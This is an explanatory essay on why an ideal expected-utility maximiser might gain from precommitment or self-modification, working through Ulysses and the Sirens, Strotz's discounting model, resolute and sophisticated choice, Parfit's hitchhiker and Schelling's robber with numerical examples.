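# Can a perfect decision-maker gain by being unable to reconsider? Precommitment and self-modification in decision theory

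## When the ability to reconsider costs nothing, and when it can

In decision theory, precommitment is an act that removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it. Self-modification is a change to the preferences, decision rule or dispositions of the mind that will choose later. Dispositions are standing facts about what an agent would do in a given situation, and other people may be able to detect them. Decision theorists have described situations in which even an agent who always picks the best available option would give something up to have fewer options. This is puzzling because an extra option should do no harm to someone who is free to ignore it. In the oldest example, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast before the ship passes the Sirens.

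The argument that extra options are harmless is sound for a single choice. If the best of three options is worth 10, adding a fourth either leaves the best at 10 or raises it. An extra option can do harm only when choices come in a series or when other people have a stake in them. An option that will be open tomorrow affects what one will do tomorrow and what others expect one to do, and both affect what today's options are worth.

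### The perfect decision-maker

A perfect decision-maker is an agent that always picks the available option with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs and preferences at the time. This definition doesn't guarantee that the agent's preferences will stay the same or that its beliefs will change sensibly over time.

An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes it in a form that fits the two main rival theories at once:

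EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

Here *a* is an act, *w* is a way the world might turn out, and u(w) is the value the agent puts on *w*. The sum runs over every *w*. The term cr(w : a) stands for a degree of belief that links *w* to *a*, and the theories disagree about which degree of belief to use.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects one expects to be best. To evaluate an act *a*, one weights the value of each possible outcome *w* by one's degree of belief that *w* would come about if one did *a*.

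In evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act they would be most glad to learn they had done. To evaluate an act *a*, the agent uses their degree of belief in *w* given that they do *a*, so the act also gets credit for good news that it does nothing to bring about.

The two rules agree whenever an act is evidence only of what it causes. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, based on a forecast of the agent's choice.

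### A case in which commitment is worth nothing

A policy is a plan that covers every situation the agent might face. An agent is dynamically consistent if the policy it judges best in advance still seems best to it when the time comes to carry it out.

Suppose a grain trader values each unit of money equally. She can sell her stock today for 55, or keep it until a crop report comes out tomorrow and then ship it north or south. The north has an even chance of a shortage. Her grain would sell there for 100 in a shortage and for nothing otherwise. In the south it would sell for 40 either way. The report has an 80% chance of being right, whether or not there is a shortage.

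Judged from today, selling the grain is worth 55. Shipping it north whatever the report says is worth 50, and always shipping it south is worth 40. Shipping north after a report of shortage and south otherwise is worth 60, because there is a 0.4 chance of a true report of shortage (0.4 × 100 = 40) and a 0.5 chance of the other report (0.5 × 40 = 20). Doing the opposite of what the report suggests is worth 30. So the best plan is to keep the grain and follow the report.

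Now suppose she starts from the last decision, where to ship the grain. After a report of a shortage, the chance of a shortage is 0.8 by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Shipping north is then worth 80, and shipping south is worth 40. After the opposite report, the chance is 0.2, so shipping north is worth only 20, against 40 for the south. The two reports are equally likely, so keeping the grain is worth half of 80 plus half of 40, or 60, which is more than she would get by selling. She arrives at the same plan as before. A contract forcing her to follow it would gain her nothing, so any fee for it would be a loss. She would lose 10 if the contract instead forced her always to ship north.

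The agreement is no accident of the numbers. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, derives it from a single identity:

Σᵢ P(eᵢ) u(cᵢ) = Σⱼ P(Aⱼ) [ Σᵢ P(eᵢ | Aⱼ) u(cᵢ) ]

The eᵢ are the ways things might turn out, cᵢ is what the plan yields in each, and the Aⱼ are the things the agent might learn along the way. The left side is the value of the whole plan today. Each bracket on the right is the value that the rest of the plan will have once the agent has learned Aⱼ. Today's value is thus a weighted average of later values, so improving any continuation that the agent has some chance of reaching improves the whole plan. The best plan therefore cannot contain a continuation that will look second-best when the agent gets there, unless the agent has no chance of getting there.

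Suppose that an agent faces finitely many choices, that its preferences stay fixed, that it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that nobody responds to how it is disposed to choose. In this baseline case, the agent gains nothing by precommitting, because working backwards from the last choice (backward induction) yields the plan that was best in advance. Backward induction also spares the agent from comparing complete plans, which Jaffray warns may be intractable even in medium-sized problems.

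### Where the result gives out

Commitment can gain a value when one of these conditions fails, and each of the well-known puzzles breaks at least one of them.

The identity holds only if the same utility function u appears on both sides. If preferences change, the later self maximises a different quantity from the one the earlier self added up. Ulysses faces this problem because the Sirens' song will make him want to stay.

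The weights have to match too, which is why Bayes' rule matters. Suppose the trader knows that she ignores bad news. If the report is of no shortage, she will still treat a shortage as an even chance, value shipping north at 50, and ship there. By her current estimate, keeping the grain is now worth only 50, so she does better to sell it for 55. She would pay up to 5 for a contract that forced her to ship south after a bad report. She still counts as a perfect decision-maker, because she never picks an option that looks worse to her than another at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proved that an expected-utility maximiser who plans to learn in any way at odds with Bayesian updating will take a sure loss in some specially built series of choices.

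The guarantee that being able to reconsider does no harm also depends on the decision-maker maximizing expected utility. Jaffray gives an example of what can happen otherwise, using an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red, which has a chance of exactly one in three, than on black, whose chance could be anything from zero to two thirds. Suppose such a person is offered a choice after a coin toss. She can bet $100 on red, or she can collect a $2 bonus and bet on black if the coin landed heads or yellow if it landed tails. The dollar bonus here stands in for Jaffray's arbitrarily small ones.

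Before the toss, the plan "black on heads, yellow on tails" has exactly a one-in-three chance of winning, because the coin evens out the unknown shares, and it also carries the bonus. After the toss, she faces a bet on a single unknown share, which she dislikes, so she takes red instead. If she foresees this, she will settle for a ticket, available only before the toss, that pays out in exactly the same cases as the plan but with a bonus of $1. Whatever the coin and the ball turn out to be, she ends up a dollar poorer than if she had followed the plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Peter Hammond showed that only a fully Bayesian agent can count on being able to follow, in every decision tree, the path it judged best at the start. Critics of his argument reject its assumption that agents must plan around their own later choices.

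Then there are other people. In the identity, the chance of reaching a branch and the payoffs elsewhere in the tree do not depend on what the agent would do on that branch. That fails as soon as somebody acts on a forecast of the agent's behaviour. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, discusses a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen that shows the effect with no change of preference at all. Row moves first and either trusts Column or guards against him. Column then either keeps faith or exploits. (The labels are plainer than the original ones. Row's payoff comes first.)

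| | Column keeps faith | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row guards | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by exploiting Row, whatever she has done. Row can see this, so she guards, and each of them gets 2. If she had not guarded and he had not exploited her, she would have got 4 and he would have got 3. If Column could first pay a small sum to make exploitation impossible, leaving him with 2.8 instead of 3, he would come out 0.8 ahead. But Row has to know about it. If Column does this in secret, Row still guards and he gets 1, his worst possible result.

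Most of the puzzles break this condition. The driver who finds the stranded hitchhiker wants to know whether the hitchhiker will pay once he is safe. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box according to a forecast of the player's choice. In the toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays someone for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not they drink it. In Chicken, each of two drivers hopes that the other will swerve first.

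The last condition is that the series of choices must be finite. Backward induction starts from the last choice, and an endless series has none. This causes the trouble in the case of Satan's apple, which Satan offers to Eve in infinitely many slices. An endless menu of options causes a related difficulty. In an example of Meacham's, an agent may name any whole number and receive that many dollars. No answer is best, because a larger number always pays more.

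### Resolution, precommitment and self-modification

A person can use several quite different means to get her later self to keep to a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a woman who wants to save for retirement but, each time she could save, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence.

She can resolve to save. A resolution is an unenforced decision about a later act. When the next payday comes, her options, payoffs and preferences are the same as they would have been without it.

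She can sign up for a scheme that takes the money out of her pay, charges a stiff penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Or, if she hates breaking promises, she can promise a friend that she will save. Either way, she makes the consequences of spending worse for her. The encyclopedia distinguishes such incentives from outright force, such as Ulysses's ropes, which removes the option. Incentives and force are both precommitment as defined at the outset, since neither changes the later self's preferences or way of choosing.

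She can also use self-modification, changing herself so that she stops preferring the indulgence or starts deciding by a different rule. The encyclopedia's examples are fanciful (a hypnotist, a drug that makes one irrational for a while), but it suggests that people often do something similar without noticing, through self-deception or convenient superstition.

Two questions separate these means: what does each of them change, and would the later self undo it if it could?

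| | What it changes | Would the later self undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Nothing | There is nothing to undo; the later self can simply act otherwise |
| Precommitment | Options or payoffs | Yes, whenever it would rather take the closed or penalised option |
| Self-modification | Preferences, dispositions or decision rule | No, if the change has worked; it carries out the plan by its own choice |

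Asking whether the saver would undo her promise helps with borderline cases. If she keeps it reluctantly and wishes she had never made it, the promise was a precommitment. If making it has changed what she wants, so that she is glad to save on payday, she has modified herself.

Many authors use "precommit" for all of these. Yudkowsky imagines people who have evolved the ability to make resolutions that they carry out automatically, with no chance of reconsidering, and he calls using this ability precommitting. Such a resolution is purely mental, yet it leaves no more choice later than a rope does. "Binding" covers any means, external or internal, of settling a later act so that no choice about it remains. Meacham defines it as the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a future plan. By this standard, the ropes are binding but the savings scheme is not, because the saver can still pay the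 penalty. Successful self-modification need not be binding either, because the later self still chooses, and does so as planned.

Whether a purely mental commitment is enough depends on the source of the problem. Ulysses's problem is of his own making, as Yudkowsky points out, so an irrevocable private resolution would solve it. The same resolution might not help Column, because Row might have no way of telling that Column had made it.

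### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Agents also differ in how they deal with a change of mind they have done nothing to prevent. A naive chooser ignores it and starts whichever plan looks best now. A sophisticated chooser predicts it and plans around it, an approach Jaffray traces to the economist Robert Strotz in 1956. A resolute chooser carries out the original plan despite it.

If the trader who shrugs off bad news is naive, she keeps the grain, expecting to follow the report, but ships north whatever it says, a result she values today at 50. If she is sophisticated, she sells for 55. If she is resolute, she keeps the grain and ships south after a bad report, even though she then prefers north, and gets 60. A sophisticated trader who can buy a binding contract for 2 gets 58. This illustrates McClennen's complaint, relayed by Yudkowsky, that sophisticated choosers retreat to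 second best, since even when they can commit themselves, they have to pay for it, unlike the resolute chooser.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on decision theory doubts that resolute choice makes sense, because choosing against one's preferences, all things considered, seems to contradict the notion of a preference. If the agent cares about honouring its earlier plans, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and the agent is just doing what it prefers. If the later "choice" is not really open, the agent is not choosing. On this view, resoluteness is either a preference for keeping to plans, which one might have or acquire, or a form of binding. Jaffray raises a more practical worry. If the successive selves are like players in a game, sophisticated choice is the credible solution, and it is unclear why a later self should cooperate with an earlier one.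 He answers that these selves share many interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another, which ought to make cooperation easier than it is between strangers.

Defenders of resolute choice mostly have in mind people like the bettor at the urn, whose tastes never change and who would be a dollar richer if she stuck to her plan. Ulysses is different because his attitudes change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on dynamic choice, McClennen and David Gauthier hold that rationality lies in the procedure by which one deliberates, and that the rational procedure is the one that best serves the agent's concerns. In some situations, an agent whose procedure includes sticking to plans does better than one who picks the best act every time. Updateless choice goes further, because it means following the policy that looked best before one's present evidence came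 in, even if that evidence now favours another act and even if the agent never actually made the plan.

Michael Bratman's theory of planning also gave plans some authority over present preferences, but he has since moved some way towards the critics' view. He suggests in more recent work that when rationality requires sticking to a plan that an agent's current preferences oppose, there may be rational pressure to change those preferences. An agent that changed them would have modified itself, and would no longer be choosing against what it wants.

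## Ulysses and the Sirens: an agent whose preferences will change

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and still get home, but he knows that their song would lure him to his death if he were free to follow it. He therefore has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Before the song, he prefers to sail on, but during it he prefers to leave the ship. His preference can change in this way even if he has no false beliefs at either time.

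It takes an enchantment to change what Ulysses wants. Robert Strotz showed that the mere passage of time can have the same effect.

### Strotz's model

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines someone with a fixed stock of goods to use up between date 0 and date T. At date τ, this person gives a plan of consumption C the value

Φ(τ) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) × u[C(t), t] dt

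Here u[C(t), t] is the value of what he consumes at date t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away t is. The integral adds up the weighted values over the whole period. A date can also matter for its own sake, as when someone looks forward to champagne on his birthday. The birthday's effect on u stays fixed, while λ changes as the day gets closer.

The best plan at date 0 spreads the stock so that one more unit would add the same weighted value at every date. Whether he still likes the plan later depends on the relative weights of the remaining dates. Suppose that in 1956 he divides his spending between 1957 and 1958. He will stick to the division in 1957 if the two years still have the same relative weight for him as they had in 1956. Strotz proved that this holds in general only under exponential discounting, where λ(t) = δᵗ for some constant δ, so that each extra unit of delay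 cuts the weight by the same proportion. With any other λ, he will generally abandon the plan, even though he has learned nothing new.

Strotz suspected that most people are born with weights that fall steeply at first and then level off. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, compares three formulas for the present value of a reward that would be worth V if it came at once but will come after a delay D:

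- Exponential: V × δᴰ
- Hyperbolic: V / (1 + kD), where k measures impatience
- Quasi-hyperbolic: V if the reward is immediate, and V × β × δᴰ otherwise, with β between 0 and 1

Under the first formula, a preference between two rewards a fixed time apart never reverses as they approach. Under the other two it can, because immediate or nearby rewards get extra weight, a pattern known as present bias. Experimenters have found such reversals in both people and pigeons. Most behavioural economists use the quasi-hyperbolic formula, which David Laibson introduced and is easier to handle mathematically, but Ainslie thinks it fits the evidence less well than the hyperbolic one. In one set of results he cites, people who preferred $50 after one year to $100 after three often lost that preference when both payments were delayed by another three years. None of these rewards is immediate, so the quasi-hyperbolic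 formula multiplies them all by the same β and predicts no reversal.

### A reward on day 10 or a larger one on day 11

Suppose an agent can have 100 on day 10 or 150 on day 11, and she values any delayed reward at half its amount (β = 0.5 and δ = 1). On day 0, the two rewards are worth 50 and 75 to her, so she plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10, the 100 is immediate and counts in full, while the 150 is still worth only 75, so she takes the 100.

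A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day would make the same switch more gradually. The rewards would be worth about 9.1 and 12.5 to him on day 0. Both would be worth 50 on day 9, and by day 10 he would value them at 100 and 75.

On day 0, the agent might arrange a penalty for taking the early reward. A penalty due on day 10 must be above 25, so that the early reward is then worth less than 75. A penalty due on day 11 must be above 50, because on day 10 she would count only half of it. A penalty that works costs her nothing, since she never incurs it. It raises the value of her prospects on day 0 from 50 to 75, so she would pay up to 25 immediately to set it up, or up to 50 out of the money she will receive on day 11.

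But on day 10, she would pay up to 25 to cancel the penalty. If whoever sold her the arrangement will also sell her a way out, she may pay twice and still end up with the smaller reward. Ulysses guards against this by telling his crew to ignore his later orders.

In *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, Bermúdez presents this kind of problem as a tree with two decision points. The agent can commit herself at the first, at a cost, or go on to the second and choose between the smaller and larger rewards. Suppose commitment costs 10, deducted from the payment on day 11. The results for the three kinds of chooser are then as follows.

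| | What she gets | Value on day 0 | Value on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 100 on day 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Sophisticated | 140 on day 11 | 70 | 70 |
| Resolute | 150 on day 11 | 75 | 75 |

The naive chooser expects to wait anyway, so she doesn't buy the commitment. The sophisticated chooser buys it because she foresees that she won't wait without it. If no commitment were available, she would use what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those she will actually follow. If she were offered 60 on day 0 in exchange for both later rewards, she would accept, since she would otherwise expect to get only the 100, which is worth 50 to her that day. The naive chooser would turn down the 60 because she expects to wait for the 150, but she would end up taking the 100.

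### How much people want to be tied

Strotz chose to have his salary paid over twelve months, although he could have taken it over nine and earned interest. Ainslie cites shoppers who buy tempting goods in small packages although large ones are cheaper, and students who set themselves deadlines for term papers. In the laboratory, animals will peck a key that only prevents a later choice between a small immediate meal and a larger delayed one.

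In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin report a randomised trial with a bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 current or former clients an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or sum they had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, but 202 of the clients (28%) opened one. A year later, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account, including those who turned it down, than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about immediate rewards than about distant ones were more likely to sign up.

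Demand was weaker for a harsher contract. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% took it. Smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months.

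Most people in both trials declined to bind themselves. Strotz had already asked why precommitment was not more common, and he answered that people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they are willing to pay to keep their options open. Suppose we change the example by adding some chance of an emergency on day 10 that would triple the value of having 100 that day, with money on day 11 coming too late to help. From the viewpoint of day 0, a free binding commitment leaves the agent 25 better off if there is no emergency and 75 worse off if there is one. She should refuse it if the chance of an emergency is above one in four.

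So a low take-up rate is hard to interpret. The people who declined may have been naive about their later behaviour, or they may have foreseen it accurately and valued flexibility more. Some may not have been present-biased at all. The trials tell us about people who misjudge themselves and have lapses, and about which products help them, but they cannot settle whether a perfect decision-maker would ever want to be tied. The example shows that one would, because its agent makes no error on either day and would still pay for a commitment on day 0.

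### Doing without the ropes

McClennen's case for resolute choice starts from the cost of commitment. In Yudkowsky's account, McClennen treats the earlier and later selves as parties in a "political economy", in which the earlier self moves first and has to allow for the later one's different priorities. If the later self would cooperate, the earlier one wouldn't have to buy rope. In the table, the resolute chooser does better than the sophisticated one by 5, whether judged by the standards of day 0 or day 10.

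As Bermúdez summarises it, McClennen's claim is that the resolute plan makes some of the successive selves better off and none worse off, compared with either paying for commitment or giving in. In the example, this is true of the comparison with paying but not of the comparison with giving in, because on day 10 the agent values giving in at 100 and waiting at 75. A defender of McClennen could reply that giving in was never really available, since an agent who expected to give in would have bought the commitment on day 0. That is a good reason, on day 0, to want to be resolute. But on day 10 she has not bought the commitment, so she can still give in, and she prefers to.

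Johanna Thoma, whose objections Bermúdez reports, thinks that McClennen's argument requires two things that no agent can combine. The selves must be close enough to care about each other's preferences and resolutions, yet separate enough that the present self's preferences do not simply override the rest. She similarly objects that Gauthier's move from acts to strategies of deliberation doesn't get rid of the changed preference. On day 10, the agent will prefer the strategy "keep to your plans, except when the reward in front of you is this tempting" to the strategy "keep to your plans".

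Bermúdez points out that decision theorists have argued mostly about whether resolute choice is rational and have said little about how anyone manages it. If the agent's present motives favour taking the 100, something has to move her to leave it. The toxin puzzle raises more sharply the question of whether she could rationally refuse to reconsider on day 10.

Ainslie suggests a mechanism that works through the later self's motives. People facing a temptation often take what they do now as a sign of what they will do next time. Suppose the agent expects two more choices just like this one and believes she will choose the same way each time. If she takes the early reward now, the series is worth 100 + 50 + 50 = 200 to her. If she waits each time, it is worth 75 + 75 + 75 = 225. She now prefers to wait, although her bias towards the present has not changed.

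Unlike McClennen's argument, this gives the later self a reason it can recognise, but only if she faces a series of choices and believes they are linked. She may persuade herself that today is an exception. Ulysses has no such series, because he passes the Sirens only once and would have no later choices to protect if he drowned.

### The Allais switch

An agent can want to commit itself even if its preferences among outcomes never change, as the bettor at the urn does. Yudkowsky gives another example, based on a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but many of them also prefer a 33/100 chance of $2,500 to a 34/100 chance of $2,400. Each gamble in the second pair is equivalent to a 34% chance of playing the corresponding gamble in the first.

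Now suppose somebody rolls a hundred-sided die at noon. If it shows more than 34, the game ends with no prize. Otherwise, a switch determines what happens at five past twelve. If the switch is set to Y, the player gets $2,400. If it is set to X, she gets $2,500 unless a 34-sided die shows 34. The switch starts at Y.

Before noon, the player faces the second pair of gambles and prefers X, so she pays a penny to move the switch. If the game is still going after noon, she faces the first pair. She now prefers Y and pays another penny to move the switch back. She is two cents poorer and the switch is where it started. If the game ends at noon instead, she has wasted one cent. Either way, she would have done better to leave the switch alone.

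An expected-utility maximiser with stable preferences can't fall into this trap. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, then after noon she prefers Y when u($2,400) is greater than 33/34 × u($2,500). Before noon, she prefers Y when 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500). The second inequality is the first with both sides multiplied by 0.34, so either both hold or neither does. She may pay once to move the switch to the setting she prefers, but she will never pay to move it back.

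This argument depends on stable preferences. The agent with the rewards on days 10 and 11 can maximise expected utility on each day and still pay for a commitment and then pay to cancel it, because its utilities change. The player at the switch has the same tastes throughout, but she does not weigh chances as expected utility requires. Resoluteness would save her the second penny, but Yudkowsky thinks it would be better to use a decision method that gives the same answer before and after noon, so that she does not need to be resolute.

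### Ropes, or a cure for wanting to swim

If Ulysses could take a drug that let him enjoy the song without wanting to follow it, he would need no ropes. The agent with the two rewards could likewise take a drug that raised the weight she gives to the next day from one half to more than two thirds. On day 10, she would then value the 150 more than the 100 and choose to wait. Taking either drug would be self-modification, whereas the ropes and the penalty are precommitments.

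Strotz noticed a similar difference in the effects of upbringing. Some people's early training changes their tastes, so that they discount at a constant rate and never need precommitment. Others learn only to behave consistently. They keep their original weights and occasionally act on them, which is how Strotz explains splurges and binges.

Curing Ulysses of his desire to go to the Sirens seems kinder than tying him to the mast, because he wouldn't have to struggle, but his contentment afterward does little to justify the cure, since the cure produced it. A drug that made him glad to drown would also leave him content, and the Sirens' song has much the same effect. To justify the cure, someone has to say which preferences are really his.

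Strotz doubted that the question of which self should prevail had an answer. He regarded a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to brothers who live off a family estate. The eldest controls the income until he dies, then the next takes over. Each might like to bind his successors with an irrevocable trust, but coming earlier gives him no special insight into what is good for the family. An earlier self can also be reckless. Someone who borrows heavily for a spree commits his later self to repaying the debt, and Strotz observes that the common law has usually refused to enforce contracts by which people sell themselves into bondage. His tentative advice was to trust people's judgement about how to divide things between dates that are all some way off, and to worry about commitments that bring immediate pleasure but leave the person worse off later. By that standard,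 the agent is a better judge on day 0 than on day 10, because on day 0 both rewards are still some way off.

Bratman's theory of planning offers a different test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a no-regret condition. An agent who takes planning seriously considers how she will see things when the plan is complete, and other things being equal, she doesn't depart from it if she will regret doing so. This favours the earlier self when the change of preference is brief. Ulysses wants to sail on before he hears the song, and he will be glad he did once he is out of earshot. The test gives much less support to someone who ties up his money at twenty to stop himself from ever changing his politics, because if he does change them and never changes back, no later self will be grateful for the restriction.

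Expected utility theory does not determine which of these tests is right. It implies that a perfect decision-maker who foresees a change in its preferences will bind or alter its later self whenever the benefits, judged by its present preferences, outweigh the drawbacks. The later self will undo the arrangement if it can and wants to. Whether the earlier self is entitled to bind or alter the later one is a moral question, and the answer does not depend on whether both selves choose perfectly.

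## Parfit's hitchhiker and Schelling's robber: being believed by someone else

Ulysses needs a commitment because what he wants will change. An agent whose wants never change can also need one, if its fate depends on what somebody else expects it to do. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver in the area and promises to pay her a large reward when they reach his home. But he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him. He knows he will break his promise, so the driver knows it too, and he spends the night in the desert.

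*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a higher-stakes version in which the hitchhiker will die if the driver leaves him, which he counts as a loss of $1,000,000. She asks for $1,000 from a cash machine in the city. She can't enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once he reaches the city, causal decision theory recommends not paying, because he is already safe and would gain nothing by it. Evidential decision theory also recommends not paying, because he knows he is safe, and learning that he had paid would only tell him that he was $1,000 poorer. If he can foresee this in the desert, he can't honestly say that he will pay.

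Unlike Ulysses, whose earlier and later selves rank the outcomes differently, the hitchhiker has the same preferences in the desert and in the city. He most wants a free ride, then a ride he pays for, and least wants to stay in the desert. In the desert, the driver's skill makes a free ride almost impossible. In the city, he is no longer in danger of staying in the desert, so only the two kinds of ride remain, and he prefers the free one.

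The driver is good at detecting lies, so the hitchhiker is worse off for knowing that he would not pay. A naive chooser who sincerely expected to pay would pass her test, then change his mind at the cash machine and keep the money. This works only as long as he is wrong about what he will do. A driver who predicted what her passengers would do, regardless of their sincerity, would leave him behind too.

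### How accurate the driver has to be

Suppose the driver does forecast payment itself. Let V be the value of the hitchhiker's life, c the payment, and p the chance that she judges him correctly, whichever kind of person he is. If staying in the desert counts as 0, his prospects are:

- Disposed to pay: p × (V − c)
- Disposed not to pay: (1 − p) × V

The disposition to pay is worth having if p(V − c) is greater than (1 − p)V, which means that

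p > V / (2V − c)

With V at 1,000,000 and c at 1,000, the threshold is about 50.03%. The driver hardly has to be better than a coin.

| Driver's accuracy | Disposed to pay | Disposed not to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 499,500 | 500,000 |
| 51% | 509,490 | 490,000 |
| 75% | 749,250 | 250,000 |
| 99% | 989,010 | 10,000 |

The threshold is low because the payment is small compared with a life. If the driver asked for $500,000, she would have to be right more than two thirds of the time. With a 99% accurate driver, it is worth being someone who would pay up to about $989,900.

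The formula assumes that the driver misjudges both kinds of passenger equally often. More generally, suppose she picks up payers with probability *a* and non-payers with probability *b*. The disposition to pay is then worth having if a/b is greater than V/(V − c), which is about 1.001 here. A timid driver who stops for only 2% of payers and 1% of non-payers easily meets this condition. If the driver stops for everybody, the disposition costs the hitchhiker $1,000 and gains him nothing.

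### Column's freedom and Row's caution

McClennen's game, in which Row decides whether to trust Column before he chooses, has the same structure with smaller gains. If Row trusts Column, he gets 4 by exploiting her and 3 by keeping faith. If she guards against him, the same choices give him 2 and 1. He does better by exploiting her in either case, so she guards and each of them gets 2. Column never makes a bad choice, but he gets 2 instead of 3 because Row can't trust him to forgo the extra 1.

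A device that visibly rules out exploitation wins him her trust and, at a price of 0.2, raises him to 2.8. He would gain at any price below 1. Row gains 2 from the device, so she has more reason than he does to pay for it. (Only one player commits here; in Chicken both can, and their commitments may collide.)

Column only hurts himself by committing in secret, because Row still guards. He gets 1 if he privately resolves to keep faith whatever she does, and 0.8 if he secretly buys a commitment device.

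He can avoid this loss by resolving to keep faith only if Row trusts him. If she can't see his resolve, she guards, he exploits her as before, and he still gets 2. If she can see it, she trusts him and he gets 3. If she reads him correctly with probability p, the conditional resolve is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) and being an exploiter is worth 2p + 4(1 − p), so the resolve is better if p is above two thirds. An unconditional resolve is better if p is above three quarters. Column needs a much more perceptive partner than the hitchhiker does, because cheating someone who trusted him would gain him as much as being trustworthy does.

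McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, describes a longer game in which the player who needs to be trusted also moves first. This player, A, can settle at once for 3 each or propose a joint plan. If B goes along, A can either complete the plan, which gives them 4 each, or take 5 and leave B with 1. If B protects herself instead, they get 2 each. B can see that A would take the 5, so she would protect herself, and A does best to settle for 3 each. B would cooperate if she expected A to complete the plan, so only A's own later choice keeps them from getting 4 each.

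McClennen suggests reading A's safe option as hiring an agent to complete the plan on A's behalf for a fee. In his account, A loses some freedom as well as the fee, and may be stuck with the arrangement if circumstances change. When a whole society relies on enforcement to make people keep their agreements, it also has to monitor them.

### A bond and a drug

The hitchhiker could make himself trustworthy by signing a bond under which he forfeits $1,500 unless the driver confirms that he has paid her. In the city, he will then choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,500, so he will pay. The bond is a precommitment because it changes only how much he loses by not paying. He still wants a free ride and still picks the best option open to him. The driver can also check a document more easily than she can judge his character.

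Parfit's other case, which he calls Schelling's answer to armed robbery, comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on conflict. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to start shooting his children unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The police can't arrive in time. Giving up the gold is dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car, but ignoring the threat is dangerous too. The man takes a drug that makes people wildly irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, saying that he loves his children and so the robber should please kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that he is in agony and asks for more. The robber now has no way to make the man open the safe and less reason to fear him as a witness, so the robber's best option is to run.

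The drug doesn't change the man's options. He can still open the safe, and the robber can still shoot. But he is no longer inclined to open the safe to prevent the shooting, and the threat depended on that inclination. Taking the drug is therefore self-modification. He could have precommitted without losing his sanity by using a time lock that nobody in the house could open before morning.

The man needs the robber to notice the change. If the drug made him unresponsive to threats without any outward sign, the robber might carry out his threat, and the man would do nothing to save his children. He would be in Column's position after the secret resolve, but with much more to lose.

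The bond and the drug both make someone else act as the agent wishes, but only the drug seems to make the agent act irrationally. The hitchhiker who pays to avoid the bond's penalty is rational by anyone's standards. The man who begs the robber to shoot his children does not seem rational, even though he had an excellent reason to take a drug that would make him do so.

### Why not simply pay?

If the hitchhiker would pay a fee for a bond that makes him hand over $1,000, why doesn't he save the fee and just hand over the $1,000?

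Yudkowsky and Soares raise this as an objection to both standard theories. Anyone who relies on bonds has to foresee the need for one, find a supplier and pay for it, which would be hard for a man dying in a desert. They argue that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had. They propose a third theory, functional decision theory, under which an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure that other people may be able to forecast, and picks the output with the best results. A hitchhiker who follows this theory will pay, so a driver who can tell this will pick him up.

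A causal decision theorist can reply that signing a bond in the desert causes the driver to stop, whereas paying in the city causes a loss of $1,000. A perfect decision-maker who uses CDT can't decide in the desert that he will "simply pay", because he will choose again in the city, where keeping the money will be the better option. To pay, he would have to choose by another rule. CDT can recommend acquiring such a rule if he has the means and the driver will notice, but not acting as if he had already acquired it.

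McClennen traces the difficulty to a principle he calls separability, which requires an agent partway through a plan to choose as she would if she faced the remaining options fresh. By this principle, the hitchhiker at the cash machine should act like a lifelong resident of the city whom a stranger asks for $1,000. McClennen rejects the principle where it stops people from getting what they want. He argues that if only an agent's own way of choosing prevents a better outcome, she has a reason to change it. Decision theorists already accept this kind of argument when they say that naive choosers should become sophisticated because sophisticated choosers do better.

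In an earlier paper, *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), McClennen also denies that someone who chooses this way acts against her preferences. He argues that she prefers the act of paying, given how she came to be there, even though she would rather have the money if she considered the outcomes alone. This answers the complaint that resolute choosers act against their own preferences, but it leaves open whether people can acquire such preferences just by seeing how useful they would be.

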